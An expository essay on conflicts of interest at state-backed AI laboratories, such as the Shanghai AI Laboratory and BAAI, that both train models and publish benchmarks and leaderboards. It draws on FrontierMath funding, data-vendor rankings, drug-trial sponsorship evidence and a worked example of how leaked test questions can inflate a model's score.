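# State-backed AI laboratories that train models and publish benchmarks: conflicts of interest in evaluation

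## Public laboratories that both train models and publish benchmarks

Several governments finance research institutes that train large AI models. Some of these institutes also publish benchmarks or rankings that engineers, buyers and officials use to compare models, sometimes including the institutes' own. A laboratory that does both is a *dual-role laboratory*. The two main examples are Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the Intern models and runs the OpenCompass testing platform, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains the Aquila and Emu models and runs the FlagEval testing platform.

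A public laboratory that tests its own models on a benchmark it publishes is in much the same position as a school whose teachers set and mark an exam that their own pupils sit alongside pupils from elsewhere. The teachers may be honest, and may know the subject better than anyone else who could set the exam, but parents comparing schools would still want to know who marked it. This is a conflict of interest, because a secondary interest could influence a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Determining whether it has done so at a particular laboratory requires evidence beyond the conflict itself.

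Private companies such as OpenAI also publish benchmarks while selling their own models. The public institutes differ in that they have government backing and tend to present their platforms as neutral infrastructure.

### The basic terms, with one question carried through

Take a question of the sort that fills tests of general knowledge: *Which gas do green plants take in to make sugar? (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide, (D) helium.*

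A *benchmark* is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, here one point for C and none for any other answer. MMLU, a well-known one, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Other benchmarks contain competition mathematics problems, or programming tasks that are scored by running the model's code to see whether it works.

An *evaluation toolkit* is the software that feeds questions to a model and scores its answers. Whoever sets it up must decide what instructions to put around each question, whether to show the model a few solved examples first, and how much it may write before it must answer. The toolkit must then find the answer in the model's output. Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question with "It takes in carbon dioxide, so the third one." A teacher would give the point, but a program that searches for a lone capital letter from A to D would give zero. The OpenCompass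 Team complains in *OpenCompass* (2026) that benchmarks differ in how they extract and score answers, and that results are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

One remedy is a *judge model*, an AI model that reads the question, the correct answer and another model's reply, and decides whether the reply is right. OpenCompass offers a two-step version in which a simple rule marks every answer first, and the judge checks only those that fail. The carbon dioxide answer would fail the first step and probably pass the second. An open-ended task, such as explaining to a ten-year-old how a plant makes sugar, has no correct letter to look for, so the judge compares the reply with one from a leading commercial model.

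A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or by users' votes. The OpenCompass team includes its academic leaderboard in the same paper, ranking about fifty models by their average score on six benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads with 81.32, ahead of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 78.98. But GLM-5 scores higher on three of the six, and without Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, both collections of very hard questions, it would come first by 90.1 to 89.6. The order can change in this way without anyone having acted improperly, because every leaderboard depends on choices like these, which its publisher makes.

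*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. If a developer collected training data from a web page containing the plant question and its answer, the model may produce C from memory. This hardly matters for such an easy question, but it matters a lot for a difficult mathematics problem, because the score was supposed to show whether the model could work out the answer. Some publishers therefore keep a private question bank, which protects against outside developers, but a publisher that also develops models could still train on the questions itself.

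### What "state-backed" can mean

A laboratory is state-backed if a government or its agencies founded it, provide most of its money or govern it. State backing is a matter of degree, and it helps to ask separately who founded the laboratory, who funds it, who appoints its head and what its mission is. A laboratory can have close ties to the state in some of these ways but not others. For example, a university can depend on government grants and still choose its own president, and a company partly owned by a state fund may focus almost entirely on sales.

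He Wei (2020), in *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, reported that the city's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2020 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, at a ceremony where investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan were also signed. The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute" that aims to develop original theory and have real effects on industry, healthcare and education. "New-type" is an official Chinese category for research organisations that have government support but more freedom over hiring and funding than the older state academies.

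The Shanghai laboratory's funding and appointments are less clearly documented. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, counts the laboratory among the state-backed institutes that lead advanced AI development in the country, a role that large technology companies play in the United States. MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory describes such institutes as having excellent resources but gives no figures. It also names the director, Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and the retailer JD.com, who took over in July 2024, but does not record who chose him. The laboratory's founding and mission therefore firmly support calling it "state-backed", but how much the state controls its daily work remains unclear.

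BAAI was founded in November 2018 with backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government, and universities and technology companies joined as partners. It is legally a non-profit and calls itself neutral, though its legal form does not establish that it is. The city regards it as a local champion. In June 2026 the municipal newspaper, Beijing Daily, described BAAI's new models as the work of the "Beijing team" in *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (2026).

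### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenCompass

The laboratory released its first general language model, InternLM, in June 2023 and OpenCompass in July, so the two projects developed side by side from the start. Liu (2024) reported in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* that the laboratory developed the second generation of the model jointly with the AI company SenseTime and two universities.

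The laboratory's 2026 models are large and focus mainly on science. On 4 February it released Intern-S1-Pro, which has about one trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), which the city government carries on its own website, says the model has 512 specialised "experts" and uses eight at a time, so only about 22 billion parameters are active at once. The laboratory released Intern-S2-Preview in August. The Intern-S2-Preview Team's *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) presents the main version, which has 397 billion parameters, as a model for long scientific tasks that involve planning and tool use. By September the laboratory had added the finished Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview, a model for research and engineering work. According to Zhao Guangli (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*,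 Atria Dawn Preview starts from GLM-5.2, a base model with 744 billion parameters, and had the best score on five of the sixteen benchmarks in its launch comparison. The GLM series is Zhipu's, so the laboratory took another developer's model and trained it further.

OpenCompass consists of a toolkit that runs the tests, a directory of benchmarks called CompassHub, and a set of leaderboards called CompassRank. A user of the toolkit specifies the models and the benchmarks. The software then runs every model on every benchmark, splitting the work across many processors, and scores the replies and prints a summary. It covers more than 100 sets of questions and supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the main Chinese developers. Developers who want a model ranked are asked to email OpenCompass either a link to the model's files or an address where the testers can query it.

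OpenCompass also publishes material that others can build on, including its CompassJudger judge models in four sizes, benchmarks such as LiveMathBench, and a file of about 4.4 million rows of model predictions from its academic tests. Its leaderboards for models that handle images have their own audience. Anyone can download the toolkit, read the code and run the same tests, which is not possible with an evaluator that publishes only scores.

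The papers name different teams, an OpenCompass Team and an Intern-S2-Preview Team, both at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's *Intern Large Models* page, from which it distributes its models, lists OpenCompass under "Toolchain", next to the programs for fine-tuning and running the Intern series, and describes it as "fair, open, and reproducible". The laboratory evidently sees nothing awkward in this, but to an outsider the evaluator does not look independent of the model developer. The arrangement does not show whether the evaluations themselves were fair.

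### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and FlagEval

BAAI introduced its Aquila language models and FlagEval at the same annual conference in June 2023. FlagEval at first dealt mainly with language models, but by the following summer it also covered audio, video and models that combine several media, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). BAAI had also enlisted more than ten Chinese universities and institutions. With Peking University it built HalluDial, which uses more than 18,000 rounds of dialogue to test whether a model invents facts in conversation. With the Communication University of China it set up a system for people to rate generated video. It had also begun work on a judge model, FlagJudge, and had led the creation of a working group on standards for evaluating large models at the IEEE, the international engineering association, so its influence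 on how people test models extends beyond its own website.

FlagEval's stated aim is to provide "scientific, impartial, and clear benchmarks, methodologies, and tools". One early component, for models that match images with text, supports BAAI's own AltCLIP and EVA-CLIP models as well as several outside ones. Another, for image generators, has 1,624 English prompts and 339 Chinese ones. Annotators labelled the prompts independently, and a third party settled disagreements. The team later added a ranking based on user votes. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where users see the output of two systems side by side and pick the better one.

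BAAI has also moved beyond text-only models. It released Emu3, which handles text, images and video together, in 2024 and Emu3.5 in 2025. At its conference in June 2026 it presented Physis-v0.1 and, for robots, RoboBrain Orca-v0. Both are "world models", which predict the next state of a physical scene. *第八届北京智源大会召开* (Shen Chunlei, 2026) reports that BAAI has released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads.

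At an event on 24 November 2026, BAAI announced a newer version, Physis-V1-Preview, a second world system, Innata-0, and a scheme for evaluating "physical AI" with four leaderboards. Zhidongxi's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that the scheme has 158 indicators and that its tests range from pure software through simulation to real robots in real rooms. The leaderboard for world models uses 1,113 questions to compare 16 video-generating systems. Another, for reasoning about physical tasks, tests 30 models on 13,262 questions from 27 public benchmarks. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, called the scheme objective and fair, and the largest and most detailed of its kind.

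One institute launched its new models and the tests for that class of model on the same afternoon, an especially clear example of the dual role. The first results, however, do not look like self-promotion. Kling 4.0, a commercial system from the video company Kuaishou, ranked first among the world models with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 against 30.3 for open ones, an unflattering result for an institute that gives its models away.

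### Similar institutions elsewhere, and government testers without models

Public laboratories outside China also train models and publish benchmarks, on a smaller scale and mostly for languages that the large American companies treat as secondary. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, the research arm of a government technology council, trains the Falcon models. In 2024 it helped to launch the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard with a community group for Arabic AI and Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, helped to develop Jais, a model for Arabic and English, and trains the K2 series. Its researchers also compiled ArabicMMLU from school examination questions. AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, produces the SEA-LION models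 for Southeast Asian languages, largely by training other developers' open models further. It also ranks models in those languages with its SEA-HELM benchmark.

| Body | State tie | Models | Benchmarks and tools | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City launched it in 2020; "national-level" institute | InternLM, Intern-S1-Pro, Intern-S2, Atria Dawn Preview | OpenCompass toolkit (over 100 datasets), LiveMathBench, CompassJudger | CompassRank |
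| BAAI | Non-profit since 2018, with backing from the science ministry and the city of Beijing | Aquila, Emu3.5, Physis, RoboBrain | FlagEval, HalluDial, physical-AI tests | FlagEval leaderboards, FlagEval-Arena (votes), four physical-AI leaderboards |
| TII | Research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council | Falcon | Arabic test sets | Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, with partners |
| MBZUAI | University that the Abu Dhabi government founded | Jais (with partners), K2 | ArabicMMLU | Arabic leaderboards, with the company Inception |
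| AI Singapore | National programme with state research funding | SEA-LION | SEA-HELM | SEA-HELM leaderboard |

Some state-backed bodies evaluate frontier models but do not train them. The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and publishes its own evaluation toolkit, Inspect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does comparable work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Neither has a model of its own competing in the tests. Both still have other interests in the results, because each answers to a government that would like its domestic AI industry to do well and relies on developers' goodwill for early access to their systems.

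### Why one body takes on both roles

The most obvious reason for a laboratory to both train models and publish benchmarks is that it cannot train a model without testing it. Developers need to measure during training whether a change has helped. When the Shanghai laboratory tried a number format that needs less computation, it tracked average accuracy on several benchmarks to check that the model learned as well as before. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the technical paper on the resulting model, lists three toolkits used for its final scores: OpenCompass, its companion VLMEvalKit for images, and AgentCompass, for models that carry out tasks with tools. When the paper appeared in March 2026, AgentCompass was still an internal program, with a release promised for later. It became available to outsiders on 30 September.

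Newer training methods bring training models and making benchmarks closer still. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and adjusts. To train Intern-S2-Preview to act as an agent, the laboratory's engineers prepared large numbers of tasks, each with a starting environment, an instruction and an automatic check of the outcome. A benchmark has the same components. Engineers who make these training tasks therefore have most of the skills and software needed to make benchmarks, and probably sometimes do.

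This explains why laboratories build tests, but it explains less well why they publish rankings of their rivals. One reason is cost. Testing fifty models on a hundred benchmarks each takes five thousand runs, some of them long, and new models arrive every week. The software also needs constant work. OpenCompass announced nine updates between February and September 2026. Most added features, benchmarks or tools, and two dealt at least partly with the interfaces through which programs query other companies' models. People must also write and check good questions, and some tests require real robots. A laboratory that already has the processors, the engineers and a public budget can do all this for much less money than a newcomer. Commercial sponsors could pay instead, but the most likely sponsors are companies with models in the ranking. Another reason is that a government that pays for an AI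 institute usually expects it to provide shared tools for the country's industry, and a testing platform is an obvious one.

The last reason is that an English-language leaderboard may be a poor measure of how well a model serves someone who writes in Chinese or Thai. Zheng and colleagues built their voting platform for a Chinese audience. It has more Chinese models than the best-known American equivalent, and its users are less technical. They report "very interesting differences" from the American platform's results. The argument is weaker for Chinese, because university groups and private firms also publish Chinese benchmarks, which a reader who distrusts FlagEval can use instead. It is stronger for the smaller languages that AI Singapore covers, where the people with enough speakers, data and money to write a decent test are often the same people who are training the model, and without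 them there might be no test.

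## What counts as a conflict of interest, and whether public funding removes it

A dual-role laboratory can have a conflict of interest in publishing a test's results even if it is the body best placed to write the test, or the only one willing to. In medicine, where long arguments over drug-company money have made the definitions fairly precise, "conflict of interest" describes the situation a person or institution is in and implies nothing about their honesty, although people often hear the phrase as an accusation.

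In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) gave an influential definition. A professional has a *primary interest*, which their judgement ought to serve, and a conflict of interest exists when that judgement "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". For a doctor running a drug trial, the primary interest might be sound results and the secondary interest might be money. Steinbrook (2004) still quoted the definition in full in *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest*. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adjusted the wording in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which refers to circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, even if nobody gives way to it.

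The primary interest in a public ranking of AI models is an accurate comparison. A publisher with its own model in the ranking has a secondary interest in that model's success. This is reasonable, since the laboratory exists partly to build good models. The committee regards most secondary interests as legitimate and objects only when they outweigh the primary one in a decision. It counts professional advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues as secondary interests, as well as money. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts people more.

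### Conflict, error, bias and fraud

A laboratory that tests its own model against ten rivals has a conflict of interest before any model has answered. Suppose one question asks which gas green plants take in. If the answer key wrongly lists nitrogen, that is an error, and every model that answers carbon dioxide loses the same point. If the engineers wrote the rule for finding answers while looking at their own model's output, the rule may work well on that model's phrasing and miss correct answers phrased differently. This is bias, which can be unintentional, whereas it would be fraud if someone saw that a rival had answered correctly and deliberately recorded a zero.

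The committee rejects two replies that people with a conflict of interest often give, that it would never affect them and that critics should judge their results instead. Outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and trying to would be slow and intrusive. Most readers cannot check the results, and the few who can may finish only after the damage has occurred. Many research decisions are also close calls with good reasons on each side, so whether others accept them depends on whether they trust the person who decided.

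Therefore, someone who points out a laboratory's conflict of interest does not have to prove that it rigged its ranking, although it is fair to ask for that proof from someone who alleges bias.

The committee judges a conflict's severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. A dual-role laboratory does badly on closeness because the developer and the evaluator are the same institution. How it does on the other criteria depends on the ranking.

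### Independence of control, money, staff and information

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in at least four ways, and it can have any one of them without the others. It has independence of control if the developer cannot decide what it tests or publishes, and independence of money if its income comes from elsewhere. It has independence of staff if the people who score the model do not work for the people who built it. It has independence of information if it can learn what it needs about the model without relying on the developer's goodwill, and if the developer cannot see the test in advance.

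Outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack independence from the developer, adequate access to the model, or both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that external evaluations typically happen because a company volunteers for them or commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Developers reportedly limit access to details of their models and set very short deadlines. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. That should give evaluators more information, but there are already tensions over what they may publish.

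A dual-role laboratory is unusually independent by some measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developers they assess or their infrastructure suppliers. It also requires that evaluators have the means to run and repeat tests and to continue their work over time.

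Many evaluators do not meet the last two conditions. When government AI safety institutes held a joint exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence.

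The Shanghai laboratory and BAAI have the processors, engineers and government backing to choose a test, run it and repeat it the next year without a technology company's help. But they cannot be independent of the developer when they evaluate their own models.

### Two private cases: FrontierMath and the data vendors

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI compiled with help from expert mathematicians. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored slightly over 25% on it in a demonstration, whereas earlier leading models had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

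Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder, a news site, reported that most of the contributing mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. In reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post in which a contractor complained about the secrecy, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was verbal.

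Epoch AI had a conflict of interest by the Institute of Medicine's definition. Its primary interest was accurate measurement, and its secondary interest was keeping a funder that went on to commission more work. It kept control, since it could test any model and publish the scores, and it had its own staff. But it was not independent of its funder in money or, for most of the problems, in information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as an example of the consequences of limited transparency and independence, and calls for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties.

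The problems withheld from OpenAI make it possible to check whether the conflict led to bias. If access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems that OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 hardest problems at least once, and five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set of 290 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the rest. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% of the visible ones and 55% of the hidden ones. Neither difference is statistically significant.

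The check shows no good sign of bias, but it is not very powerful. Epoch AI had withheld solutions to only 53 problems in the main set, too few to rule out a modest advantage. OpenAI could also read those 53 questions, and a developer with good mathematicians may not need the solutions.

Ordinary errors were common in the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A faulty answer key can lower any model's score, regardless of who built the model.

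Some data vendors sell developers material to train models on and then rank those models. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss Scale AI, whose SEAL leaderboard ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere on private questions while both companies were its customers. Such a vendor has an incentive to write questions that suit its clients. To see what could happen even if a vendor resisted this incentive, Bansal and Maini simulated two honest vendors.

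Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o to stand in for the experts at one vendor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those at the other. Users of a popular public leaderboard rated the two models about equally. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. They then gave both copies 805 new requests and had GPT-4o and Claude each pick the better reply. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude did so 60.9% of the time. On the Elo rating scale, the GPT-4o-trained copy led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 when Claude was.

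The choice of judge can therefore change a ranking even when nobody is dishonest. The experiment is limited because a disagreement between two judges does not alone show which one is biased, and because AI models are an imperfect substitute for human experts. Bansal and Maini say that they do not see the effect in SEAL's current rankings. But it could easily occur in a dual-role laboratory, where the same ideas about what makes a good answer may guide both the training and the marking.

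*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists being paid by developers and selling services to them as possible conflicts of interest for evaluators. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. A laboratory that ranks its own model has a more direct conflict, because it is auditing itself.

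| | Epoch AI testing OpenAI's models | A data vendor ranking its clients | Shanghai AI Laboratory ranking an Intern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Epoch AI can test any model and publish, but needs permission to share questions | The vendor writes and marks the test | One institution oversees both activities |
| Money | OpenAI paid for the benchmark | Clients buy training data | One institution pays for both activities |
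| Staff | Separate | Separate from the clients' staff, but the same experts may write training data and mark tests | Differently named teams with one employer |
| Information | OpenAI sees most problems; Epoch AI withholds some | Questions are private but may resemble the data sold | Outsiders cannot tell what the teams share |

### The argument against the dual role

The argument against letting a laboratory that trains models also publish rankings without further checks has three premises: readers rely on the ranking, the laboratory gains if its own model does well, and it makes choices that outsiders cannot see. If all three are true, the laboratory is asking for more trust than its position justifies and should provide some safeguards for readers.

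Readers plausibly rely on these rankings, but the evidence is thin. Wen Fei (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, says that benchmark scores affect a model's reputation and the valuation of the company behind it. Bansal and Maini likewise say that evaluations are critical to decisions about products and investment. Neither source gives figures for how many buyers or officials choose models by CompassRank or FlagEval. OpenCompass advertises a recommendation from Meta's AI division, but an engineer who tests models privately with the toolkit relies on the laboratory's software, not its ranking. Readers who consult several rankings also depend less on each one.

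The publisher's gain is easier to establish, since it need not be financial. A high ranking for its own model can bring attention, recruits and a better case for next year's budget. But a publisher caught favouring its own model would lose the reputation that made its ranking worth reading. How much this deters a publisher depends on the chance of getting caught. A commercial system topped BAAI's first leaderboard for world models, as one would expect if the institute values its reputation as a judge. It is harder to know how such an institute would behave if its own model were a close second.

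Hidden discretion varies widely between rankings. OpenCompass's academic leaderboard has little of it, since the benchmarks and code are public. The laboratory still chose the six benchmarks, but that choice is visible. CompassBench, for which OpenCompass writes its own questions, is less open. According to OpenCompass's *CompassBench 介绍*, the project has published the scoring rules and sample data since July 2024, so outsiders can see how the test works but not the full set of questions. The August 2024 edition used subjective marking for the language and reasoning sections and for part of the programming section.

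*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) accepts that private tests can reduce contamination, but points out that the curator then has sole control over access, task changes and scoring. The Institute of Medicine committee observed that the more closely a research study follows standard methods, the less room there is for improper influence.

The premises are strong enough to justify safeguards, at least for private tests that include the publisher's own model, but not to show that laboratories that train models should stop publishing rankings. The committee would let a conflict continue if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Its example is a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery and helps design an early trial, because the trial may need that person's expertise to be safe. AI Singapore's tests in languages that few others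 cover may be a similar case, but this is harder to argue for another general test in Chinese or English.

### Evidence from drug trials

Some of the best evidence on how often interested parties actually get the results they want comes from medicine, where researchers have compared trials by who paid for them. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices.

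Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 out of 100 other trials found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials to do so. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. They found no clear difference on harms, but had only four papers on them.

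More worryingly, inspecting a trial's methods may not reveal bias. The sponsored trials were about as good as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

More recent figures show the same pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in about 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding.

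Some of the gap could be innocent, because companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising, and those trials would succeed more often anyway. The Cochrane reviewers nevertheless conclude that there is an industry bias which the standard checks cannot explain. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, agrees and describes how it could arise. A company can choose a convenient comparison treatment, dose or trial length, interpret the data generously, and leave disappointing trials unpublished.

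A benchmark publisher has similar choices. It decides which tasks to include, how to word the instructions and which results to release. But I don't expect the effect to be the same size. Anyone with enough processors can rerun a public benchmark, while readers of a trial report have no practical way to repeat the trial. A leaderboard ranks dozens of models, and their makers have reason to complain if they are treated unfairly. A successful drug can also earn its maker billions, while the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI give many of their models away. The comparison is closest for private tests, because rivals who suspect unfair treatment can't rerun the test to check.

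Companies or their contractors design, run and write up most of the trials that the companies sponsor, and Sismondo finds it more natural to describe them as acting in their own interests than as having a conflict. The same distinction applies to a laboratory that both trains models and publishes benchmarks. When the Shanghai laboratory reports scores for Intern-S1-Pro in its own technical paper, it acts as a manufacturer, and readers can discount the scores accordingly. When it publishes a ranking that it describes as fair, it asks readers to trust it as an impartial evaluator, and this second role creates the conflict.

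### Whether public money makes a laboratory neutral

Wen makes the opposing case in a profile of Zhai Guangtao, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also holds a post at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and leads the OpenCompass team. Wen argues that companies have an obvious conflict of interest when they evaluate themselves, and that universities are more neutral but often lack the resources to maintain a large testing platform for years. Academics also need novelty to publish, so they keep proposing new measures that nobody maintains afterwards. Wen says the Shanghai laboratory, as a new-type research institution, can take a "relatively neutral" position and invest in a fair platform for the long term.

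The claim of neutrality is Wen's. In the words Wen quotes, Zhai says only that long-term support for a fair ranking that reflects models' true level is necessary and worthwhile.

Much of Wen's argument is sound. An institute with enough public funding does not need fees from the companies it ranks, so it can avoid the data vendors' position. It also does not need a developer to pay for its benchmark, whereas Epoch AI did. It can keep a platform running after the paper about it appears, a continuity that Adan and colleagues found missing elsewhere.

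But the argument deals only with profit and resources. Wen does not mention that the laboratory trains the Intern models, which compete with the companies' models. If the Intern models rank well, the researchers who build them stand to gain recognition and perhaps promotion, and the laboratory's leaders can show the results to the people who approve its budget. These are secondary interests in the committee's sense, and public funding creates some of them, because a public institute has to justify its cost. The government may also want a domestic model to rank near the top. Zhai also told Wen that the ultimate purpose of evaluation is to improve training, which would tie the laboratory's evaluation work more closely to its model development.

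Medicine gives another reason not to equate the absence of a profit motive with neutrality. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that studies without industry money reported larger benefits. Researchers with no drug to sell may still want a striking result to publish. Industry-sponsored studies did reach favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance.

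Public funding does the most to keep an evaluator neutral when none of the models being compared are its own. The Shanghai laboratory is sometimes close to that position. When it compares Gemini with GLM on a public benchmark, for example, it has much less at stake than the companies that made them. It has a direct interest when the comparison includes one of its own Intern models, and it may have an indirect one when the comparison includes a model from a company it works with.

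## Knowing the test questions in advance

When the Shanghai laboratory writes a test used to rank its Intern models against others, it has the questions and its rivals may not. This matters little for a public benchmark, which any developer can download and train on. The advantage is largest when the questions are private, because secrecy prevents other developers from training on them but does not prevent the laboratory that wrote them from doing so.

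That advantage can take several forms, some more blameworthy than others. Suppose the question about which gas green plants take in to make sugar belongs to a private test. An engineer who copies the question and its answer into the training data, knowing that the model will be tested on it, is cheating. The question could also get in by accident, as part of a large dataset that another team passed on and nobody checked against the test. Or an engineer could leave the question out but train on very similar ones, such as "What do leaves absorb from the air to build glucose?" A developer who collects enough text from the web will train on similar questions without trying.

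Someone who has seen the test might remember that it contains a lot of plant biology and suggest adding botany textbooks to the next training run, without copying any questions. Botany textbooks are good training material, so adding them leaves no trace of the test's influence, and the person may not notice it either.

### The OpenCompass question bank

According to Wen, the OpenCompass team has built an internal bank of more than 100,000 questions. In 2025 it planned to publish them gradually, perhaps 500 a quarter, so that other researchers could reproduce results without the whole bank becoming contaminated at once. At that rate a full release would take fifty years, so almost all of it would stay private for as long as anyone is likely to use it.

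The August 2024 edition of CompassBench covered seven areas: language, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming, following instructions, and acting as an agent with tools. OpenCompass states that the real mathematics and agent questions differ from the published samples but are similar in type. The samples give outside developers a fair idea of what to expect, which reduces the advantage of an insider who knows only the style of the test, but does much less to reduce the advantage of one who has read the questions.

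A rule that kept the Intern training teams away from the private bank would help more, but there is no public sign of one. OpenCompass's rules for CompassBench do not include one. *OpenCompass*, the team's 2026 paper, does not discuss the bank, and Wen's profile of Zhai, the team's leader, mentions no such separation. The laboratory may well have an internal rule, but readers deciding how far to trust the ranking cannot tell whether it does.

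Twelve of the paper's thirty authors, allowing for one variant spelling, are also credited on the laboratory's 2024 technical report on InternLM2. At least three more are credited in *Intern-S1* (2025), the report on a later model. The shared names do not show that anyone used the bank for training, because such reports credit the people who ran the tests as well as those who chose the training data, and people change jobs. But the overlap makes it unsafe to assume that the differently named teams are separate groups of people.

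Wen also reports that the OpenCompass team has adopted "integrated training and evaluation" as a goal. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but an awkward goal for a team that also guards a private test, unless the team can show that it uses different questions for improving models and for the test.

Some outside developers also see the questions, because OpenCompass has to send them to the maker's servers to test a commercial model that is available only there. Xu, Wang and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) that the provider could keep the questions for later training. But the provider sees them only once testing has begun, and without the answers, so they help it only if a later edition of the benchmark reuses them.

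### How much a leak is worth

The benefit of a leak depends on how many questions leaked and how well the model would have done on them anyway. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, *f* the share of the test's questions that leaked, and *q* the model's accuracy on the leaked ones. Then:

observed score = (1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*

If a model would score 60% on a 500-question test without a leak, but 50 of the questions leaked (*f* = 0.10) and it gets 95% of those right, its score is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.635, an increase of 3.5 percentage points.

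Luck can also raise a score by this much. If the model has a 60% chance on each of the 500 questions independently, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500, or about 2.2 points. The leak adds about 3.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and a model that had not seen the questions would exceed its true accuracy by at least that much about one time in eighteen. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck but would not reveal the leak, because outsiders do not know *p* and so cannot tell whether a score of 63.5% reflects the model's ability or the leak.

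But 3.5 points can matter a lot in a ranking. On the academic leaderboard in *OpenCompass*, the eighth-place model averages 75.33, and another 3.5 points would move it up to fourth.

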